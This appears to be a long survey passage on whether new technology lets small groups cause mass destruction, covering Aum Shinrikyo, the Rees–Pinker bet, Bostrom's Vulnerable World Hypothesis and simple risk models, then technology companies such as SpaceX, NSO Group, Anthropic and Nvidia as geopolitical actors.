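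They still expect only a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers, because AI does not provide materials, money or trust between members, and untrained people often fail under stress. The technology is changing fast, so they call for regular reappraisals of this forecast. Some of their reasons are also likely to last longer than others. A better AI model could replace a missing specialist, and a group that needed fewer recruits would have fewer chances to let in an informer. But it would not make guns and bombs less effective, so most groups would still have little reason to switch.

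That last point applies least to people who want mass death for its own sake, because they have no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian see more danger in cults and in "nihilistic violent extremists", an FBI category for people whose hatred of society leads them to seek its collapse. Aum had also rejected the usual reasons for restraint, and its biological programme failed mainly because it lacked skill.

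### How much a few cases can prove

Aum and the sender of the anthrax letters are the only non-state actors known to have tried to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed. Aum was also very unusual. Bleek blames its failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, so a more disciplined group might do better. But few groups have had Aum's money or such inattentive police. Danzig and colleagues compare the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

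There may have been many more failed attempts than the public record shows. Nobody outside the cult understood Aum's biological attacks until the sarin attack led to its leaders' arrest, and a group that failed and gave up might leave no trace. Governments may also know of more serious attempts. The National Research Council learned late in its review that investigators had searched an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests found traces of anthrax DNA in some samples, but the results were inconsistent and nobody could grow live bacteria from the samples. The council asked for a fuller examination that included the classified documents.

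The skill needed for a technique can also fall over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that laboratories now buy and learn to operate. In the roundtable, Lynn Eden asks whether the gene-editing tool CRISPR will similarly reduce the skill needed for other laboratory work. Montgomery adds that the Soviet failure with genetic engineering is a poor guide, because the programme was so badly run that it is surprising it produced anything useful. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether AI models can supply the missing skill.

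## Theories of what happens when destructive capability spreads, 2000–2021

From about 2000, several writers argued that, despite Aum Shinrikyo's failures, technology would soon give individuals the destructive power that only governments had held. The early arguments relied on examples and analogies. By 2019 a few researchers had defined the danger more precisely and modelled parts of it mathematically, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter most.

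### Super-empowered individuals

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman popularised the phrase "super-empowered individual" in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree*, his 1999 book on globalisation. He meant a person who can use global networks of communication, finance and travel to influence world affairs without going through a government. Some did good, such as Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for a campaign against landmines that she helped organise by email. Friedman called others "super-empowered angry men". When the United States fired cruise missiles at Osama bin Laden's camps in 1998, Friedman pointed out that a superpower was attacking one man. Bin Laden is an imperfect example, because he also had a trained organisation and the protection of the Taliban government.

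In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the idea of individual power more literally. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and huge factories, but he expected the new technologies to require mostly knowledge. Some of their products could also copy themselves, so an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, could keep multiplying after its release. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research.

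Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave a similar warning in *Our Final Century* (2003), putting civilisation's odds of surviving to 2100 at no better than even. He worried about accidents as well as attacks.

Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution and the Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum accepted much of this picture in *The Future of Violence* (2015), but paid more attention to defence. They described a world in which anyone can attack people far away and be attacked by many others. One of their cases is a hacker in California who took over the computers of women and girls and blackmailed them with what he found. Wittes and Blum thought governments and the companies that run networks and sell devices would have to share the work of protecting people. The hacker is a realistic example of what one person can do from home, but he harmed hundreds of people at most, and the claim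 that an individual could kill millions depends mainly on biology.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Under the terms, casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against the prediction, with the money going to charity.

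Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause such a disaster, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, who described the bet in the Spectator in December 2024. Besides organised terrorists, Rees feared "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses, and he expected regulation to work about as well as the drug laws. Pinker replied that an extreme event of a kind that has never happened before is unlikely. He also thought very few people want senseless destruction, because otherwise every city would have bombings and sabotage daily.

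Covid-19 easily passed the bet's threshold of a million casualties, but it counts only if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) explained that neither man had expected an event with such an ambiguous cause. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this test from a Metaculus forecasting question, *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020), which closed in January 2025 with the answer "no", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

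Pinker's win is poor evidence about what happened in Wuhan. Ridley notes that most of the agencies had expressed no view either way, and that one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. In late 2024 Pinker put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees thought the odds had also shifted toward a leak. Twenty-three members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of pathogens disagree. They write in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though the group did not receive all the information it had asked for.

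Even a proven leak would support only part of Rees's argument, because an accident among trained scientists at a well-funded institute would not show that lone individuals had gained the power of states. But it would expose a gap in Pinker's argument, because the rarity of murderous motives does not prevent accidents.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these fears their most general form. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since nobody can un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck rather than by careful policy.

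Bostrom's main thought experiment concerns the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion without fissile material, by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

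Bostrom imagines a world in which people could easily make nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries. In his optimistic scenario, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate these materials, send police on frequent raids and execute people on the spot for possessing them. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to build any more.

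The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

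- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

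Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with unusual motives can cause it | Policing of individuals in every country |
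| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people gain from actions that each do slight damage | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology that seems safe has a disastrous hidden effect | Caution, if everyone else is cautious too |

In Bostrom's Type 1 scenarios, the easier an attack is, the less destructive each one needs to be to bring down civilisation. If a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success would be enough.

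The other types of vulnerability in Bostrom's hypothesis don't require destructive capability to spread, so evidence that small groups remain weak would count only against Type 1. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s partly because neither superpower expected to find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike first. As an example of a hidden danger, Bostrom cites an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which physicists expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

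Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals extremely effectively, and establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two would give only limited protection.

### What happens when many people have the means

In a note to his paper, Bostrom observes that as more people become able to take some action independently, the probability that somebody takes it approaches one. In a simple model, this can happen quickly.

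Suppose that N actors could each cause a catastrophe, and that each does so in a given year with probability q. The chance that one actor does nothing for a year is 1 − q. The chance that all N do nothing for a year is (1 − q)^N, and the chance that they all do nothing for T years is (1 − q)^(NT). The probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

When q is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of N, q and T, so making each person half as dangerous helps as much as halving the number of people with the means. The table uses a q of 1 in 100,000.

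| Actors (N) | Chance in one year | Chance in 50 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% | About 6,900 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5% | About 690 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 39% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 99% | 7 |
| 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 0.7 |

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, uses the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a technological civilisation lasts. He counts only actors who could both obtain a civilisation-ending weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

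To see how far biotechnology might raise that number, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 585,000 publications with 1.56 million different author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on at least five publications. He thought that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so each year, the chance of disaster would reach 1% in ten years and 50% in about 700. Sotos recommended planning around the 1% threshold, because the number of capable people could rise faster than anyone expects.

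The publication count is a generous estimate of how many people could make a weapon, because many people who have used a genetic technique could not. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms. His model also assumes that a weapon never fails once someone uses it, whereas Aum's biological attacks failed repeatedly.

The value of q is an even larger problem, because nobody has measured it. With 100,000 capable people, lowering q from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion lengthens the median time to catastrophe from eight months to about 7,000 years. The model shows that a tiny individual risk can add up, but it cannot establish how large the total risk is.

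The model also treats the actors as independent, but twenty cult members who plan one attack together are closer to one actor than to twenty, and a famous attack might inspire several more. And it keeps q constant, although police, doctors and engineers would learn from failed attempts.

Sotos argues that letting q, each actor's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, vary around its average would only shorten a civilisation's life, so his figures are a best case. This is correct if some people are more dangerous than others, since one person certain to act outweighs any number of harmless ones, but not if the variation reflects our uncertainty about how dangerous people are in general. Suppose there are 1,000 actors, and q is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of catastrophe over 50 years falls from 39% to 32%, because there is a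 50% chance that q is zero and no catastrophe can happen.

Sotos also uses his model to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, since all of them might discover biotechnology before they settle other planets. The astronomer Carl Sagan called a similar conclusion "quite premature" in 1978, in a passage that Michael Nielsen (2023) quotes at the start of his notes on Bostrom's hypothesis. The failure to find other civilisations is weak evidence for any particular theory of how civilisations end, because humans may be among the first.

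### How many people want mass death?

Pinker objects that very few people want mass destruction, and past attacks support this. Bostrom replies that very few may still be too many. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who want such destruction and whom no punishment would deter. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people.

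The danger depends on how many people have both the motive and the means, so it matters a great deal whether the weapon still takes specialist skill. If only Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors had the means, and one person in a million had the motive, the expected number of dangerous people would be 0.18, so most likely there would be none. If a technology gave everyone the means, there would be thousands. This calculation treats motive and skill as independent, which they may not be. Long scientific training might put off angry, impulsive people, but someone determined to kill could train for that purpose. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, one trained specialist did choose to attack.

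Pinker's point about the lack of precedents is weaker. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 6%, there would still be about one chance in twenty of getting through 50 years without one. Fifty years without a catastrophe makes a very high risk unlikely, but it can't rule out a risk of 1% or 2% a year. It is even weaker evidence about a future in which many more people have the means to cause a catastrophe.

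Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would greatly reduce the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one, a hundred or ten thousand willing attackers to bring down civilisation, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. That gap covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of the range if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten. Motives matter more while a weapon is new and only a small group of specialists can use it, because their employers can screen them.

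### Can defence keep up?

The simple model leaves out defenders, who can also use new technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

They illustrate this with software flaws. An attacker wants a "zero day", a flaw that the defenders have not discovered and so cannot fix. Suppose a system contains F flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defenders find D, with each side searching at random. The defenders will have found a share D/F of the attacker's discoveries, so the expected number of zero days is

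A × (1 − D/F)

If the system has ten flaws and both sides always make the same effort, the results are as follows.

| Flaws that each side finds | Expected zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and the defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. But the number of flaws is finite. Once the defenders find most of them, the attacker's discoveries become less and less useful, and when the defenders find all of them, the attacker has none left to use.

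Ground invasions follow the same pattern. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its forces across many possible landing sites, then concentrated their troops on five beaches in Normandy. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every site more easily.

Defenders benefit from growth only if they can eventually cover every way in, and if full coverage of a point stops an attack there. Missile defence probably does not meet both conditions. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through, or about 2.5 in an attack of ten and 250 in an attack of a thousand. Adding interceptors would help only up to a point, because they would eventually get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think full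 coverage is more plausible against swarms of drones, because defending drones can hover in place and attack several targets in turn.

The software model makes two strong assumptions, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws are added during the search. If both sides used similar automated tools, they would find more of the same flaws, which would help defenders. But programmers keep writing new code, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded in 2019 that the short-term effect of automated searching was unclear, but that sufficiently good tools would favour defence. The use of AI models to find flaws has since begun to test that prediction.

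They left attacks with pathogens for future work, and Sotos is much less hopeful about defence against these. He expects attackers to have a succession of different weapons, each needing its own remedy. Defenders would have to detect an outbreak, identify the cause, develop a treatment, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease took hold. A government would also have to make the right decision in time.

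This is a good argument against relying on a separate treatment for every disease. It applies less well to measures that work against many diseases at once, such as air filtration and outbreak monitoring, both of which Bostrom recommends. These come closer to covering every route of attack. Even so, defences against disease must meet a higher standard than software security. A software company benefits if successful attacks fall by half, but if one release could kill billions, the defences must hardly ever fail.

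### Choosing what to invent

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The comparison makes invention look like a lottery, although people choose what to research, whom to fund and what to publish. They also affect how dangerous a technology becomes after its invention. Nuclear physics would have been more dangerous without safeguards on fissile material, and those safeguards were a political choice.

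Bostrom accepts that the urn image has limits, and suggests adding balls whose texture hints at their colour, strings that connect some of the balls, and a crowd of people reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations". The revised image allows for what he calls differential technological development, or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order of inventions can matter even if someone will eventually make all of them, because a defence that arrives before the weapon means people are never exposed without it. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for easier bomb-making. He would also have a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine to make it.

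Choosing not to develop dangerous technologies has limits too. Stopping technological development altogether would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers a catastrophe in itself. Joy's narrower proposal, to give up particular lines of research, is more realistic, but the same research often leads to cures. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, began his discussion of the bet with the benefits of biomedicine, noting that average life expectancy had risen by seven years in a quarter of a century. Sotos thinks that any civilisation will want to cure genetic disease and will learn how to cause it in the process.

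### Surveillance and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom's other two remedies would give governments far more power. He illustrates extremely effective policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something equally effective, because one state without it could shelter someone able to start a pandemic. If a state refused on grounds of privacy, Bostrom thinks other states would have reason to treat it much like a failed state that harbours pirates.

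He argues that if states wait for a clear threat, they might act too late. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next, while a surveillance system takes years to build. One option is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

Bostrom concedes that somebody could use such a system for other purposes, and calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". A despot could use it to prevent any rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it to enforce its views, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never give up power. As partial safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He does not claim that the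 benefits outweigh the dangers.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against Nick Bostrom's case for enlarging state power. Critics of that case have a strong argument from history. Twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own people, while no small group has killed more than a few thousand in one attack. Expanding surveillance would raise the risk of mass killing by states, which has happened many times, to reduce the risk of a small group devastating civilisation, which has not yet happened. That could still be worthwhile if Type 1 technology, which would make such destruction easy for small groups, were clearly on its way, but the case is weak while its arrival remains speculative. Harsh surveillance might also radicalise people and so enlarge what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilisation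 even at great cost to themselves.

Even a very accurate system that watched everyone would flag many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, that would be about 8 million innocent people in a world of 8 billion, or about a thousand for each of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's one-in-a-million residual. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of several great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is a tenth of this system's ratio.

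Bostrom suggests that it may be prudent to begin with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter identity checks on biotechnology suppliers' customers. These measures would intrude on far fewer people than broader ones. They work best while dangerous techniques still require a laboratory or a specialist supplier, and he warns that the protection they provide might be temporary.

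## Technology companies as geopolitical actors, 2010–2026

Rees and Bostrom worried mainly about what individuals and small groups might do with new technology. Large companies raise a different problem, because some already control things that governments need. A company can gain power over states by owning infrastructure they depend on (SpaceX's satellites), by selling capabilities that only strong states used to have (NSO Group's spyware), or by deciding who may use a powerful new technology (Anthropic's AI models). Scholars disagree about whether any of this has weakened states.

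### The "technopolar" thesis and its critics

The British political economist Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that governments were losing authority to firms and markets. She was interested in structural power more than armies. By structural power she meant the ability to set the conditions under which everyone else has to act. New products cost more to develop and went out of date sooner, so firms had to sell them worldwide, and governments had to compete for the firms' investment. Governments were also writing more rules than ever, but Strange thought they were regulating the details of daily life while losing control of the economy.

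In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the biggest technology companies hold a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they write and enforce its rules. He also argued that economies, politics and national security increasingly depend on that space. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google stopped serving Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, although no law or court required the companies to do so.

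Bremmer has since revised the thesis. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), he and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argued that governments could not regulate AI well unless they included the companies in the negotiations. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), he described a fusion of corporate and state power, in which a few technology leaders had gained great influence over the US government, while the Chinese government had brought the companies under its control. The new version fits events better but is harder to refute, because a fusion could mean that either side has captured the other.

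*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) argues that governments can use company-owned networks against their opponents. Global networks tend to develop a few large hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. Companies own many of these hubs, but the government of the country where a hub is located can order its owner to help it monitor what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an opponent (the "chokepoint effect"). The US Treasury used data from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, against terrorists. In 2012, under strong American pressure, SWIFT also disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Only a government with legal authority over a hub and agencies able to exploit it can do this, so the United States benefits far more than most countries.

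If Bremmer's original thesis is right, big companies should often get their way when they disagree with governments, even those of their home countries. If Farrell and Newman are right, home governments should usually prevail over their companies, and other states should be vulnerable to both.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk activated it within hours, and Ukraine's army came to rely on it for communications and flying drones.

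In September 2022, Ukrainian troops near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, lost their Starlink connection while trying to surround Russian positions. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* summarises a July 2025 Reuters investigation in which three people said that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage there. He feared nuclear escalation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. The Asian Age (2025) reported that panicked Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon but got few explanations. SpaceX called the investigation inaccurate without specifying any errors. Ukraine still recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson two months later.

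Elon Musk, a businessman, decided whether Ukraine's military could carry out an attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea when he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink coverage there. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first claimed that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the attack. Isaacson later corrected this, as coverage there had never been on.

The US government dealt with the problem by becoming a customer, which should have made clear who was in charge. In 2023 the Pentagon agreed to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. It also became the biggest customer of Starshield, a military-grade service that uses the same satellites. It has spent billions of dollars on the two services and bought dedicated satellites, including a spy constellation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*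 (2026).

In mid-October 2026, Starshield terminals stopped working on fast-moving Ukrainian drones. They soon worked again, but only at speeds up to about 160 km/h. The limit slowed the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian Shahed attack drones, and it complicated strikes in occupied territory. Full speed returned on 24 October, after ten days (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026). Zoria's *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (2026) reports that the limit was back by 12 November, although SpaceX denied changing anything.

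Nobody has established who ordered the October limit. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, which was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Ukrainian officials who called Washington heard the same. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said nobody at the White House had ordered a slowdown.

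Musk's own statements also differ. On 15 October he wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and decided any limits. On 24 October he wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of the commercial Starlink service by using it for drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Both could be true, since they concern different services, but an adviser to President Zelensky replied that earlier restrictions already prevented such use of the commercial service.

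The White House explanation has more support. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) cites a CNN report that SpaceX executives and defence officials also gave this explanation to lawmakers in private. But the executives had an obvious reason to blame somebody else.

If the White House gave the order, it used a chokepoint of the kind Farrell and Newman describe. If Musk did, he restricted a service that his own government had bought for an army at war, which would be strong evidence for Bremmer's argument. Either way, Ukraine lost out because it had no equivalent network to switch to. In 2025 SpaceX had more than 7,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, while OneWeb, a European-owned competitor, had about 650.

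Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, wrote to Musk on 20 November that SpaceX had given no substantive response to repeated requests for a briefing. He warned that the committee could not authorise money for "government systems that the government will not fully control". Congress can attach conditions to funding through the annual intelligence bill, but it has not yet done so, and it is unclear whether Himes has the votes.

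### Spyware for governments

Breaking into a modern phone without its owner noticing used to take a capable intelligence agency. NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sold governments this ability in a product called Pegasus. Pegasus can read messages, copy files and switch on the microphone, and some versions infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. NSO said in 2021 that it had 60 customers, all government agencies, in 40 countries.

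In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received a text message with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. Instead of opening the link, he sent it to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The researchers found that it would have installed the spyware Pegasus through three iPhone flaws unknown to Apple. Later investigations found signs of Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in countries including Mexico, Hungary, Poland and India.

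The spyware Pegasus moved power mostly from citizens to governments. It also narrowed the gap between governments that could build such tools and those that could only buy them. Its maker, NSO, gained much less independence than the product might suggest, because Israel's defence ministry had to approve every export. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon* (2022) that Israeli leaders used these approvals to win diplomatic support, and that Mexico and Panama shifted towards Israel in UN votes after buying the spyware. Israel reportedly also blocked a sale to Ukraine because it did not want to anger Russia.

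In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell it technology. The ratings agency Moody's warned soon afterwards of a growing risk that NSO would default on about $500 million of debt. WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019 over the hacking of about 1,400 users, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but also banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which was probably the greater loss for a company that sells access to phones. American investors bought NSO in 2025.

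The sanctions punished one spyware supplier but did not end demand. The FBI had bought and tested Pegasus before the blacklisting but decided not to use it in investigations. In 2025 the US immigration agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel. Governments that condemn the spyware trade also buy from it, so a company on good terms with Washington can still do business.

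### Deciding who may use powerful AI

AI companies can limit who gets to use their most capable products. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials in several US agencies before releasing the model to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic chose who could use the model first, and officials then talked with the company about how the government might benefit.

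By November Anthropic had turned this into a regular arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides which to accept.

Anthropic's control over who can use its model resembles an export licensing office run by a company. A government agency that refuses a licence usually has to follow rules set by law, and applicants may be able to appeal, whereas Anthropic can change its rules when it likes. Its control is also weaker than a government's because it only works while no competitor sells a similar model with fewer restrictions.

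On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

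Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers could improve their models in other ways while staying under the limit.

If the companies agreed to limit themselves, they would be making decisions about public safety that people normally expect from governments. But they have not agreed on anything yet, and a private agreement would have no police or courts of its own to stop a developer that broke it. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The companies might therefore need a government's permission to limit themselves and its help to enforce the limits.

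### How China disciplined its technology companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai criticising Chinese financial regulators. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell shares worth at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest such sale in history. Ten days after the speech, and two days before trading was due to begin, the authorities stopped the sale.

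The Chinese government then took action against the wider technology industry. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. That summer the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Within days, regulators opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York Stock Exchange the following year and paid a fine of $1.2 billion. Ma largely disappeared from public life and gave up control of Ant in 2023.

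Ant and Alibaba had almost no bargaining power they could use against the Chinese government, even though they handled payments and shopping for hundreds of millions of people. By Bremmer's original reasoning, that reach should have given them a great deal. But withholding their services would have harmed their own customers, and the government could have jailed their managers and replaced them. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during the crackdown.

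The Chinese government's victory over its technology companies also hurt the government, because it frightened investors and entrepreneurs whom the economy needed. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and other executives to a public meeting and encouraged private business. By then China was competing with the United States in AI and wanted the companies' help, but it could set the terms because it had already disciplined them.

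### Chips and the companies that rent them out

Since 2022, the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips by restricting exports from Nvidia, which designs most of them. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in overseas data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule therefore depends on private companies to find out who their customers are and what they are renting.

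This is close to what Farrell and Newman would predict, because a government is using private companies to deny something to a rival. But Nvidia has sometimes persuaded the government to change its policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls would only help Chinese chipmakers, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia gained access to a large market by lobbying, an old form of corporate influence, and still needed the president's consent.

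### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most direct test so far began in late 2025, when the US Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its AI model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

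Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that no supplier could have a veto over the military. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods.

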